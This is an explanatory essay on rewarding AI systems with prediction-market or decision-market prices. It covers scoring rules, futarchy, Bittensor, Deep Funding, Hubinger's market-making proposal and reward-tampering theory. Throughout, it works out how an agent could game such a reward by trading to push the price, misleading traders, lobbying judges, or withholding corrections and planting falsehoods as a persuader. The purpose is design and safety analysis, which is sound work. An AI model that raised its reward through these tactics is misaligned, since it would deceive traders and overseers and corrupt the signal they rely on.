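# When an AI's reward comes from market prices it can trade on or influence

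## Rewards, prediction markets and decision markets

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. People who think the event likely buy, people who think it unlikely sell, and the resulting price serves as a running estimate of the event's probability. Some proposals use this price as the reward for an artificial intelligence (AI) system, meaning the number its training or pay depends on. This causes little trouble as long as the system cannot influence the price. But a system that can trade in the market, sway its traders or affect the event itself can raise its reward by moving the price, without doing better work.

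Suppose an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by taking its own actions) submits a plan. In six months, a panel of human judges will say whether the plan was good. Meanwhile, traders buy and sell a contract that pays $1 if the panel approves and nothing if it doesn't. The agent's reward depends on the contract's price at noon today, and the price is now $0.60.

### Reward, and why anyone would take it from a price

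A reward is a number that scores what an agent did. Reinforcement learning is training that uses these scores. A standard textbook, quoted in Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target*, defines it as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The agent tries something, a program computes the reward, and training adjusts the agent so that whatever scored well becomes more likely.

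Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, describes one method in current use for large language models (LLMs), Group Relative Policy Optimization. The model writes many answers to the same question, a grader gives answer *i* a reward $r_i$, and training weights each answer by

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. Suppose the model writes 32 answers, and one earns a reward of 1 while the other 31 earn 0. The good answer gets a weight of about 5.6 and each bad one about −0.18, so training pushes the model hard towards the reasoning behind the one success. Nothing in the formula depends on *why* a reward was high. If one attempt in 32 happened to nudge a market price upwards and collected more reward for it, training would strengthen that attempt too.

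(It doesn't follow that the trained agent wants reward, or thinks about it at all. Turner argues that in general it will not: reward shapes the agent's behaviour during training, and what the agent ends up pursuing is a separate question.)

The designer cares about the panel's verdict but uses a price as the reward, mostly because the price is available at noon and the verdict takes six months. If the agent had to wait for each verdict, it would get two rounds of feedback a year on successive plans. *FutureWorld* (2026), a training environment for agents that forecast real events, does wait for outcomes. It stores each forecast along with the searches that led to it, looks up the outcome on a scheduled date, and only then computes the reward. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, point out that a later market price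 can supply a reward while the outcome is still unknown.

A price is also less noisy than a single verdict. Levy gives the example of a die. A model that gives a six one chance in six is right, but whenever a six comes up, that round of training gives a higher reward to a model that was certain of it. Similarly, a plan with an 80% chance of approval will be rejected one time in five, and a reward based on the verdict would then give the plan no credit, while a reward based on a price of 0.80 would still give it credit. Levy trained small models to match the current prices of the 512 busiest yes-or-no questions on Polymarket, a large online prediction market, and got better results than from training on outcomes. I would give this comparison limited weight, since the runs on outcomes used different questions and a different source of information.

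All of these studies trained models to forecast events they had no part in, whereas the price in the panel case is on the agent's own work.

Early prices can also cut review costs, but only if the panel doesn't judge every plan. The designer can send a random tenth of the plans to the panel and refund all trades on the rest. Traders can't tell in advance which plans the panel will see, so they have reason to price each one carefully.

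### Reading a price as a probability

A contract that pays $1 with probability *p* is worth *p* dollars on average. If the price is $0.60, a trader who puts the chance of approval at 0.70 expects to make 10 cents on each contract bought, and a trader who puts it at 0.50 expects to make 10 cents on each contract sold. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until neither side wants to trade further. In *Designing Markets for Prediction*, Chen and Pennock (2010) therefore describe the price as approximately a real-time consensus forecast.

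Whose consensus, though? Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, worked out an answer for traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, a common way to model people who dislike large losses. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *q*, facing a price $\pi$, wants to hold

$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

contracts, where a negative number means selling. Setting purchases equal to sales gives a price equal to the traders' average belief, with each belief weighted by the wealth behind it. Say one trader has $1,000 and believes 0.80, and another has $3,000 and believes 0.40. At a price of 0.50 the first wants to buy 1,200 contracts and the second wants to sell 1,200, so the market clears there, well below the simple average of 0.60. A trader with a large budget counts for more, whether or not that trader knows more.

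Under other common assumptions about risk, the price differs from the average belief. The gap is usually about a percentage point or less when beliefs lie within a ten-point range, and larger when beliefs are widely spread or the price is near 0 or 1. The price is also not the share of people who expect the event. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while about 62% of people in polls thought Bush was the likelier winner. These numbers are compatible because many people can each think a candidate is only slightly ahead.

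Real market prices forecast well overall, but their errors tend to occur at particular prices or times. In *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026), none of the trained models beat the latest market price on two standard measures of probability forecasts. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades and found that purchases below 10 cents lost about 19 cents per dollar, while purchases at 90 cents or more earned slightly under one cent per dollar. The confidence interval for the 19-cent loss includes zero, and the loss becomes a 4-cent gain if related contracts are grouped and each group counts equally. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that sports prices on the US exchange Kalshi matched actual frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but departed from them sharply near its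 end.

A price of 0.60 with six months to run is outside both problem ranges. But this evidence comes from public markets on topics such as sport, politics and cryptocurrency, and it may not apply to a contract on one plan, which might attract only five traders.

Chen and Pennock note that prediction markets suit events with a clear outcome that someone can check afterwards. Whether a plan was good is not such an event. Using the panel's approval as the outcome makes the contract workable, but traders then forecast what the panel will say, even where they think the panel will be wrong.

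### Order books and automated market makers

Polymarket's participants trade with one another through an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell. If the best offer to buy is at 0.59 and the best offer to sell is at 0.61, anyone who wants a contract immediately pays 0.61, and once that offer runs out, pays the next seller's price. If nobody is offering the other side of a trade, it doesn't happen, so the price in a market with few participants may not reflect what they know. In theory, perfectly rational traders should also refuse to trade with one another, because one trader's gain is another's loss and they should suspect that anyone willing to trade knows something they don't.

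An automated market maker is a program that always offers to trade, at a price that changes with each purchase. It can lose money, and whoever wants the forecast covers the loss, which a good design keeps below a fixed limit. This subsidy gives informed people a reason to trade. Because the program takes the other side of every trade, a single trader can move the price with nobody else present. In the panel case, that trader might be the agent.

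### Paying for honest forecasts

A designer with a single forecaster doesn't need a market. A proper scoring rule is a payment for forecasts that is highest on average when the forecaster reports what they believe. The best-known one for present purposes is the logarithmic score, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, writes as

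$$s_i = a_i + b\log(r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that actually occurred, and $a_i$ and $b$ (which is positive) set the size of the payment. Take $a_i=0$, $b=1$ and natural logarithms, and a forecaster who believes the panel has a 0.60 chance of approving:

| Reported chance of approval | Score if the panel approves | Score if it rejects | Average score the forecaster expects |
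|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.60 | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.673 |
| 0.90 | −0.105 | −2.303 | −0.984 |

An honest report has the highest expected score, because exaggerating to 0.90 raises the score if the panel approves, but the added penalty if the panel rejects outweighs that gain.

The economist Robin Hanson turned this into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast if they agree to receive the new forecast's score and pay out the old one's. The mechanism works as an automated market maker, and Chen and Pennock reported in 2010 that the logarithmic version had become the standard choice for prediction markets.

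The guarantee of honesty covers a forecaster who cares only about the expected score. The agent in the panel case is rewarded for a higher price regardless of its accuracy, so a price of 0.90 earns it more than 0.60 whatever the panel is going to say.

### Conditional contracts, decision markets and futarchy

So far the plan has been settled, but often people are still choosing between options and want to know what would happen under each. For this, Hanson first set out the conditional contract in 1996, in which the exchange cancels the trade and refunds both sides unless a stated condition holds. The example in Hanson's *Policy Markets* is a bet on whether the United States will go to war, cancelled if Bill Clinton loses the presidential election. Traders neither gain nor lose if Clinton loses, so they need consider only the case where he wins, and the price estimates the probability of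 war given that he wins. A second market, cancelled if Clinton wins, estimates the probability of war given that he loses, and the two prices can be compared.

A decision market is a set of prediction markets, one for each option. In *My Best Idea*, Hanson (2026) defines decision markets as speculative markets that "advise specific decisions by estimating decision-conditional outcomes". For example, three competing plans might each have a contract on panel approval, conditional on that plan going ahead. If the contracts trade at 0.60, 0.45 and 0.30, the market favours the first plan. Once someone adopts it, traders in the other two contracts get their money back.

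The prices can be advisory or binding. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) imagines a binding case in which a company, OldTek, has two conditional markets in its own stock. Trades in the first stand only if the chief executive leaves, and trades in the second stand only if the chief executive stays. If the price in the first market is clearly higher, the board must dismiss the chief executive. "Clearly" might mean that for 90% of the last week of a quarter, the highest offer to buy in the first market exceeded the lowest offer to sell in the second.

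Futarchy applies the binding version to government. Voters choose the goals, and their representatives define a measure of national welfare, *W*, which officials calculate after the fact. Speculators then trade on what *W* will be if a new policy *N* passes and what it will be under the status quo *Q*. The policy becomes law when the market clearly estimates that

$$E[W \mid N] > E[W \mid Q]$$

that is, when expected welfare is higher with the policy than without it. Hanson's slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". He presents it as an engineer's proposal that deserves prototypes, with thirty-three design issues to work through, and makes no claim to have proved that it would work. (Some of the hardest objections concern proposers who can trade on their own proposals.) A reward taken from a price has something of futarchy's binding character, because training acts on the number without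 anyone stopping to ask whether it deserves belief.

### Informed trading and price manipulation

Every trade puts pressure on the price, so that alone can't make a trade illegitimate. Hanson's lecture slides, *Conditional Markets*, sort traders by what they privately know or want. Informed traders know something about what the contract will pay. Noise traders act at random, and liquidity traders want to offset a risk they carry elsewhere. Bias traders want the price itself to be higher or lower.

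The market needs informed traders because its price is supposed to reflect what they know. Suppose the agent has run private tests of its plan, thinks the chance of approval is 0.75, and buys until the price reaches 0.70. It expects a profit, and its trades make the price a better forecast. If the agent instead thinks the starting price of 0.60 is right but still buys until the price reaches 0.70, paying 0.65 on average, it expects to lose 5 cents on each contract. It accepts the loss because its reward depends on the noon price. This is price manipulation, which means trading to change the price rather than because the trader thinks the price is wrong.

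Traders can profit from manipulating a market even without an outside reward. Chen and Pennock describe bluffing, in which a trader who knows something first trades the wrong way to mislead the others, then profits by correcting their mistakes. But the agent is more like the OldTek chief executive. Someone about to lose a job might gladly lose money in the market to keep it, so Hanson's suggested charter makes the chief executive trade under their own name, which lets observers allow for the bias.

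The agent is likely to have both motives when it trades. It wrote the plan, so it may well know more about it than any other trader, and it also gains from a high price regardless of what it knows. When it buys, the other traders have to guess how much of the order reflects what it knows.

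## Ways of turning a market price into a reward

The agent in the panel case gets more reward when the noon price is higher. A designer could instead use the same market to reward the agent for its trading profit, for a forecast close to the price, or for changing the price with new information. This choice determines which ways of influencing the market increase the agent's reward.

| What the designer rewards | Reward in the panel case | Can the agent trade? | What settles the market |
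|---|---|---|---|
| The level of the price | The noon price | It needn't, but it gains if it can | The panel (some real designs never settle) |
| Trading profit | Payouts minus what the contracts cost | It has to | The panel |
| Closeness to the price | Higher when the agent's forecast is nearer the price | It shouldn't | The reward doesn't depend on settlement |
| A change in the price | The gap between the price before and after the agent acts | It usually supplies information instead | What a person finally believes |

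Suppose again that the price is 0.60 and the agent thinks that is right, but it buys until the price reaches 0.70. A reward for the level of the price rises by 0.10, and a reward for the size of the change is 0.10. A reward for forecasting close to the market price is at its maximum if the agent forecast 0.70. Only a reward for trading profit discourages the purchase, because the agent expects to lose money on it.

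### Rewarding the level of a price

Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people for AI work in newly created cryptocurrency, has tied its payments to token prices for much of the time since February 2025. The network consists of subnets, each with its own competition and token, which anyone can buy with TAO, the network's main currency. Under the original rule, the network divided new TAO among subnets in proportion to their token prices, which Bittensor described as a way to encourage development on the most valuable subnets. The TAO goes into the pool where the subnet's token trades, and participants receive the subnet's token. According to Bittensor's *Emission* (2026), 18% of those tokens go to the subnet's owner, 41% to the miners who do the work, and 41% to the validators who score the work and the validators' backers.

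A subnet's token never settles, unlike the contract on the panel's verdict, so someone who pushes its price too high can't lose money through a later ruling.

Bittensor's *Net Tao Flow Algorithm* (2025) raised a different problem. A price reflects past purchases, so it can stay high while money is leaving, and the network then goes on paying a subnet that investors are abandoning. From November 2025 to June 2026 the network instead paid according to a moving average of purchases minus sales:

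$$S_i(t) = (1-\alpha)\,S_i(t-1) + \alpha\,(\text{buys}_i - \text{sells}_i)$$

Under this rule, the benefit of buying a large stake once and holding it would fade, and the buyer would have to keep buying to maintain the benefit.

In June 2026 Bittensor went back to prices. The rule in Bittensor's *Emissions* (2026) uses a slow moving average, to blunt sudden coordinated buying, and cuts the share of a subnet that directs its miners' rewards to its own owner. Since 27 July 2026, a date that comes from Taostats' *Price-based emission shares*, the network has also multiplied each subnet's share *s* by

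$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1+(\theta/s)^3}$$

where $\theta$ is normally the 32nd-highest share. A subnet at $\theta$ keeps half its weight, a subnet at half of $\theta$ keeps 11%, and a subnet at twice $\theta$ keeps 89%. An owner who doubles a small subnet's smoothed price, and so takes its share from half of $\theta$ to $\theta$, therefore raises its weight about ninefold, where a proportional rule would have doubled it. Smoothing makes a brief spike nearly worthless, but just below the threshold a sustained rise now pays much better than before.

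In older subnets, the network spends part of the TAO on buying the subnet's own token, so a higher price leads to purchases that support the price.

Bittensor is only a related case because it pays developers and doesn't use the price to train a model. But a subnet's owner has the same two options as the agent in the panel case, improving the work or buying the token.

### Rewarding trading profit

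Deep Funding, a scheme that funds the open-source software behind the Ethereum blockchain, combines a reward for the price level with a reward for trading profit. *Deep Funding* (Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, 2025) describes markets on the share of credit each software project would get if a jury evaluated it. The prices determine how much money each project receives, so its developers gain from a high price. Traders, whom the designers expect to be AI systems, profit or lose according to the jury's scores, which rewards them for making prices accurate. Anyone can trade, including the developers. The operators had $350,000 to distribute, according to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*.

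The jury evaluates only some projects, just as the panel might review a random tenth of the plans. Anyone who thinks a price is wrong can trade against it or pay for a jury evaluation, and a volatile price can also trigger one. Yeung and colleagues expect the threat of evaluation to deter manipulation, so that paid evaluations stay rare. But part of their argument that prices will be accurate depends on the operators choosing at random which projects to evaluate. If volatility triggers evaluations, someone who moves a price slowly and then holds it steady is less likely to trigger one.

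The jury's verdicts also have problems. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of how the operators collected them, reports that about 20 jurors completed the process, and that jurors in an earlier trial disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects ranked higher. The hardest task was dividing a project's credit among the software libraries it relies on. An AI system suggested weights, and the project's maintainers typically corrected perhaps four to seven of them.

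Contestants in a parallel forecasting competition took advantage of this. Anas, in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, used the AI-suggested weights as the main guide to the jury's answers, assuming that most jurors change only a few. In another contestant's model, a library's rank in the AI's list accounted for 60% of the measured importance of all inputs. The public jury data covered just three projects, and this competition rewarded accuracy rather than trading profit. But traders have the same reason to predict the weights that jurors see first, so if jurors rarely change them, the market price is partly a forecast of what the AI suggested.

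Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026) describes a much smaller test, in which 113 people traded on how Clément Lesaege, one of Deep Funding's designers, would rate 16 films. Lesaege watched five of them, including the three with the highest prices, and his ratings settled those five markets. A judge who chooses what to watch by price is using the market to make a decision, which creates further problems when only the markets for the chosen options settle.

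Trading profit can also be used to test forecasting models. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which models placed simulated bets whenever their forecasts differed from Polymarket's price, and made a profit. Simulated bets don't move the price, so the profits don't include the cost of moving it or any benefit from doing so.

### Rewarding closeness to a price

If the market price is a good forecast, a designer can train a model to match it. The model sees a question and some news, states a probability without trading, and gets a higher reward the closer that probability is to the price.

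Levy trained models this way and scored them by average negative cross-entropy, a measure of closeness on which higher is better. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved from −1.66 to −0.42. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, scored −0.62 when given the same short news summaries. But the trained models followed the summaries even when they were wrong. One summary reported that the June 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Iran had already collapsed in a way that would count, and a model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%.

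In October 2026 Levy added a note about leaked prices. Of 1,024 news summaries, one contained the exact market price and seven contained figures close to it. By Levy's calculation, these could have changed the gap between two models by at most 0.039, too little to explain the result. But a model with free access to the internet could look the price up, and a reward for closeness to the price would train it to do so. In the note, Levy gives another reason to discount the comparison between training on prices and training on outcomes. The runs on outcomes divided rewards by their standard deviation, which later work found makes forecasts less well calibrated.

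A model trained only to match prices has little chance of beating the market. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend combining prices with outcomes. In an earlier method, Danny Halawi and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if it lay within 15 percentage points of the market price in the direction of the actual outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, any forecast from 60% to 75% counted as correct. Another option is to base the reward on the outcome and add a penalty for departing from the price, with a smaller penalty where few people trade.

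Whether the price or the outcome is the better label depends on how many similar events there are. For a rare event such as a presidential election, the price is better because a single outcome is so noisy. Over many similar events, outcomes are better because the luck in them averages out, while any error the prices share remains. A price from partway through the period can sometimes be better than both, because traders by then know things they could only guess at earlier.

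Lee and colleagues also consider questions that have no market, such as whether ChatGPT had a positive effect on English teaching. For these, they suggest training a model's early forecast towards a later model forecast made with more information. That would help with vague questions like whether a plan was good, but the label would also come from a model, and its mistakes could pass into the training.

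#### Historical and live prices

Rewarding a model for how close its prediction is to a market price is much safer when that price already exists. If the model must predict what a contract cost on 3 March last year, nothing it does now can change the price, so it can score better only by giving a closer number. If it must predict tomorrow's price, it can also move the price toward its prediction. For example, it can forecast 0.90 and then buy until the price reaches 0.90, or publish something that persuades other traders to do so.

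*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) describes a theoretical stock market in which a model trains on prices that existing traders set. Once deployed, the model submits orders that depend on what the price turns out to be, and those orders help determine that price. The training data therefore describe a market without the model. This makes them safe to train on, but it may also make them a poor guide to what happens after the model starts trading.

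*Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) uses the safe version. Its models could look up only the news and market data available on a given date before predicting a stock's future return. Training used prices up to 29 December 2023, and the first test decision was on 1 May 2025. On the paper's own scale, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 24.0 to 47.0, and a 30-billion-parameter model reached 54.7, compared with 52.4 for the best frontier model tested.

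(The price may still be wrong, of course. If somebody manipulated it last year, the model learns to reproduce the manipulation.)

A designer can also take questions from a prediction market and ignore its prices. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) trained a model on questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, but a second language model set the reward by grading each stretch of the first model's work against a set of criteria. Trading could not change that reward, though the first model might still learn to earn high grades without forecasting better.

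### Rewarding a change in the price

Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) is a proposal for training an AI system to answer questions that people can't easily check. It uses two models. The predictor estimates what a person will think at the end of the process, and the persuader earns its reward by writing text that changes the estimate. For a yes-or-no question, training goes as follows:

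1. The predictor reads the question and any text so far, and gives a probability $p_t$ that the person will finally say yes.
2. The persuader, which can query the predictor, writes a new piece of text meant to move the person as far as possible from $p_t$.
3. The predictor reads the new text and gives $p_{t+1}$. The steps repeat until the predictions stop changing.
4. The person reads everything and gives a final probability, $p^*$.

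The predictor's score at each step depends on how close $p_t$ was to $p^*$. The persuader's reward at each step is $|p_{t+1}-p_t|$. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and throws the persuader away.

Suppose the question is whether the agent's plan is good, and the predictor starts at 0.60. The persuader points out that the budget leaves out staff costs, the prediction falls to 0.30, and the persuader earns 0.30. It then points out that a grant covers those costs, the prediction rises to 0.50, and the persuader earns 0.20. If the person finally says 0.50, training pushes the predictor's opening estimate for similar plans from 0.60 towards 0.50.

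No money changes hands, but the design grew out of a thought experiment about a market. Imagine a trader with a small budget *k* who can't move the price *p* by trading but can change the event's probability to *q*. The trader buys whichever side will gain, and expects a profit of

$$k\,\frac{q-p}{p}\ \text{ if } q>p, \qquad k\,\frac{p-q}{1-p}\ \text{ if } q<p$$

With $100 and a price of 0.60, raising the probability to 0.90 earns $50 and lowering it to 0.30 earns $75. Either way, the profit grows with the distance between *q* and *p*, so the trader looks for the action that changes the event's probability most. If the price is stable with such traders in the market, it must already account for everything they could do. Hubinger replaces the event with a person's belief and the trader's actions with arguments. A stable prediction is then an estimate of what the person would think after hearing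 every argument that could change their mind.

At this intended equilibrium, the predictor gives the right final answer immediately, and nothing the persuader writes can shift it. Lies shouldn't help, because exposing a lie would also move the prediction and so earn a reward. Hubinger would make lies easier to expose by letting the persuader question a saved copy of the model that wrote an earlier text and inspect that copy's internals.

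#### Short-sighted training

The scheme needs a persuader that cares only about its reward for the current step. One that planned ahead could release its evidence a little at a time. This problem had earlier led Paul Christiano to give up on a similar idea, Katja Grace's proposal to pay a liar for changing your mind. The persuader could also collect extra reward by moving the prediction away from the truth and then back. Suppose the honest evidence would take a prediction from 0.50 to 0.20. Showing it immediately earns 0.30, but first raising the prediction to 0.90 with a misleading text earns 1.10 in total, 0.40 for the rise and 0.70 for the fall.

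Hubinger presents this need for short-sightedness as an advantage. Many training methods need a model that doesn't plan beyond the current episode (one complete run of the task), and it is hard to tell whether a model's planning stops exactly there. Here a model shouldn't plan across steps at all, so an overseer would only have to detect whether any such planning exists. That may be easier than measuring how far the planning reaches, though nobody has yet shown this in practice.

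In the comments, a critic argued that the reward still might not lead to the intended equilibrium. In one example, someone has flipped many coins, and a person who can look at only one at a time must estimate the number of heads. The person counts the known heads and assumes that half the remaining coins are heads. If the predictor gives the true number from the start, the persuader can't change anything and earns nothing. A persuader that reveals one random coin per step, and sometimes none, can keep the predictor uncertain and earn a small reward each time.

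Hubinger replied that a properly short-sighted persuader would take the predictor as given and wouldn't consider how its own habits had shaped the predictor's training. The critic asked how anyone would train such a model. Hubinger suggested ordinary reinforcement learning on single steps plus extra checks on the model's reasoning, and said it was unknown whether this would work.

#### Persuasive falsehoods

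The predictor learns to predict what the person will believe, which may be false. A commenter named Ofer described an especially bad case, in which the persuader's first text convinces the person of something false and persuades them to stop reading. The predictions then stop changing, the predictor is accurate, and the persuader earns the largest reward available.

Hubinger's main answer is that a misleading argument stops earning reward if some other text can undo it, because the predictor will learn to expect the correction. This works only if the person keeps reading and can follow the correction in the time available. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments might remain more convincing than any true one, even after the person has heard all the counterarguments. In that case the training would work as designed and produce a predictor of false beliefs.

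Another objection is that market making can require a person to see many more steps than AI safety via debate, an older proposal in which two AI systems argue before a human judge. Suppose the task is to add up *N* numbers and the person can add only two at a time. In debate, the AI systems can repeatedly halve the list until they reach a disputed sum that the judge can check. This takes a number of steps proportional to log *N*, while in market making the person has to see about *N* steps. Hubinger proposed letting the persuader cite the predictor's own answers on shorter lists. This works for sums because every answer depends on a simpler one. For a question such as whether a plan is good, it may be unclear which questions are simpler, and two wrong answers could each support the other.

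#### Tests with language models

Holmes built a toy version in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), using existing language models for both roles and no reinforcement learning. Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues ran a larger version in *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), also without training the models. In each run, one language model played both the predictor and the persuader, and known answers replaced the human judge. The predictor gave a claim, a reason and a probability. The persuader then wrote one sentence meant to shift that probability as much as possible. The exchange ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of one another.

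The table shows the change in accuracy between the first prediction and the last, in percentage points, averaged within each family of models.

| Test | GPT | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Common-sense morality (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.1 | +0.7 |
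| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Most of the benefit came from the Qwen models. Across the other two families, accuracy fell in 20 of 45 combinations of model and test. The largest gain was 20 points, for a mid-sized Qwen model on the justice questions.

These results provide little evidence about the reward. Neither role received a reward, so no model had learned that misleading text increases its reward, and the persuader was instructed not to make up information. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides. Comparing the last answer with the first also credits the market with any improvement a model would have made just by thinking again. Ofer's objection is about a persuader trained to change human beliefs, and neither experiment included one.

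#### Paying for information after hearing the reply

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) studies how to pay for information when the seller knows more than the buyer. Buyers can't judge information before they see it. One existing solution lets a language model inspect the information for the buyer and then decide whether to buy it, but the model may itself lack a fact that would change its judgment.

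In their example, a buyer gives an event a probability of 0.1. The seller knows two facts. The first alone would raise the buyer's estimate to 0.4, but the second is a correction that would bring it back down to 0.2. If the buyer pays according to how valuable the information looks on arrival, the seller earns more by leaving out the correction.

The paper's remedy for training AI systems is to keep asking for more information until nobody expects to gain by adding any, and only then to work out what each piece was worth. With the logarithmic score, the example gives these values:

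| Information | Estimate moves | Value as it looks on arrival | Value once both facts are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fact | 0.1 to 0.4 | +0.31 | −0.05 |
| Correction | 0.4 to 0.2 | +0.09 | +0.09 |

Under the delayed payment, whoever supplies only the first fact loses a little, and whoever corrects it gains. The paper illustrates the example with the seller's gains if the event happens, but the table averages over both outcomes, as the paper's definition of value requires. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh say the method generalises market making. Hubinger's reward depends on the size of a movement in either direction, so a persuader would earn 0.3 for the misleading fact and another 0.2 for the correction, at least until the predictor learned to expect both.

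The paper proves that if everyone plays this game perfectly, the first model offers the most valuable information that nobody can profitably add to, and all later models stay silent. The proof assumes that the buyer draws the right conclusion from whatever information is offered and that sellers can't misstate facts. The theorem therefore doesn't address persuasive falsehoods of the kind Ofer described, which exploit a buyer who reasons badly.

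Even an ideal buyer can end up with the wrong answer if the right one costs too much to defend. In another of the paper's examples, a buyer must choose between two options, and the right one is worth 1 more than the wrong one. One cheap piece of information points to the right option. Another cheap piece wrongly seems to refute it, and answering the refutation costs 100. Nobody will spend 100 to protect a gain of 1, so the first model never offers the information that points to the right option. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the buyer's loss can never exceed some measure of the cost of defending the right answer, but they have not yet done so.

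## When a trained agent will try to move the price

An agent that earns a reward for a high price, and can also trade, has two things to weigh. In the panel case, its objective is

$$U = w \times P_{\text{noon}} + \text{trading profit}$$

Here *w* is the value to the agent of a price rise of 1.00. If *w* is $100, a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 is worth $10.

The agent can raise the noon price in four ways:

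- It can do better work. Traders who see a stronger plan will pay more for the contract.
- It can trade, buying contracts until the price rises.
- It can sway other traders, for example by publishing a summary that leaves out the plan's weaknesses.
- It can change what settles the contract, for example by lobbying the judges.

The designer wants only better work, but the agent earns the same amount for a point of price however it got there.

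How far the agent will push the price by trading depends on *w* and on how much each purchase moves the price. Suppose that each contract it buys raises the price by λ, nobody trades against it, and there are no fees. The price starts at *p*, and the agent privately puts the chance of approval at *q*. If it buys *x* contracts, it expects

$$U = w(p+\lambda x) + x\left(q-p-\frac{\lambda x}{2}\right)$$

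This is largest when $x = w + (q-p)/\lambda$, which moves the price to $q + \lambda w$, so the price ends up $\lambda w$ past the agent's own estimate, $q$.

For example, let λ be 0.001 and *w* be $100. An agent that agrees with the starting price of 0.60 buys 100 contracts and takes the price to 0.70. It expects to lose $5 on the contracts and gains $10 in reward. An agent that believes the price should be 0.75 buys 250 contracts and takes it to 0.85. Each agent leaves the price 0.10 above its own estimate. A smaller *w* shrinks this distortion but doesn't remove it, because the first few contracts bought above the agent's estimate cost only slightly more than the agent thinks they are worth. A trading fee would make the smallest pushes unprofitable. If the designer trains on the price alone and gives the agent a budget to trade with, trading losses no longer reduce the agent's reward, so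 it gains by spending the whole budget.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a trader with much the same objective. A financial benchmark is a reference price, and theirs was calculated from trades. One trader, the manipulator, owned something whose value depended on the benchmark, while many background traders followed simple rules and had no stake in it. Some of the manipulator's strategies came from reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market itself but gained significantly more from the benchmark. The case is related but not identical, because the benchmark measured a market value and not the quality of the trader's work.

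### Reward tampering

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) use causal influence diagrams to determine when an agent has a reason to interfere with the process that computes its reward. In these diagrams, squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides.

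The agent may have a reason to influence anything that lies on a path of solid arrows from a decision to a reward in the diagram. Influencing anything outside those paths can't be a means to reward. Being on a path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason to influence something, because an arrow shows only that an effect is possible.

In the panel case, the agent's decision affects the plan's quality, which affects the traders' beliefs, then the price and the reward. The agent can also move the price directly with its own orders, or change the traders' beliefs by sending messages or influencing the judges, whose verdict the traders are trying to predict. Every path to the reward goes through the price, so it is hard to block the unwanted paths and keep the one through better work.

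Everitt and colleagues distinguish several ways an agent can interfere with its reward. It can tamper with the reward function, the program that turns information into a number. For instance, some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. An agent can also tamper with the program's inputs, like a hypothetical self-driving car that exploits a GPS fault to appear to be at its destination. Finally, designers often train reward functions on people's judgements, and an agent can tamper with that feedback. Everitt and colleagues group this with tampering with the reward function, because the feedback determines what the function becomes.

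The program in the panel case reads the noon price and multiplies it by *w*. None of the unwanted routes changes that program. Buying contracts and misleading traders both change the number it reads, so they resemble input tampering. Influencing the judges is closest to feedback tampering, but the resemblance is weaker because the verdicts don't train the program and affect the reward only because traders try to predict them.

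The classification also depends on which part of the world one treats as the reward function, and Everitt and colleagues accept that this is true of their definition. If the whole market counts as the reward function, taking in a plan and returning a number, then a purchase changes the function itself.

### Whether a permitted trade counts as tampering

In this theory, a purchase can count as tampering even if the designer allows the agent to trade. An agent tampers with an input if it changes how the input relates to the facts that matter, and the change goes beyond the range the designer intended. For example, a robot that turns its head changes what its camera shows without tampering, but a robot that tapes a picture of a diamond over the lens is tampering.

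The noon price should track the chance of approval. The agent that believes this chance is 0.75 buys 250 contracts. If it is right, the first 150 make the price a better forecast by raising it from 0.60 to 0.75, and the last 100 make it a worse one by raising it to 0.85. The agent can buy all 250 in a single order, so nobody else can see at what point it starts tampering with the price.

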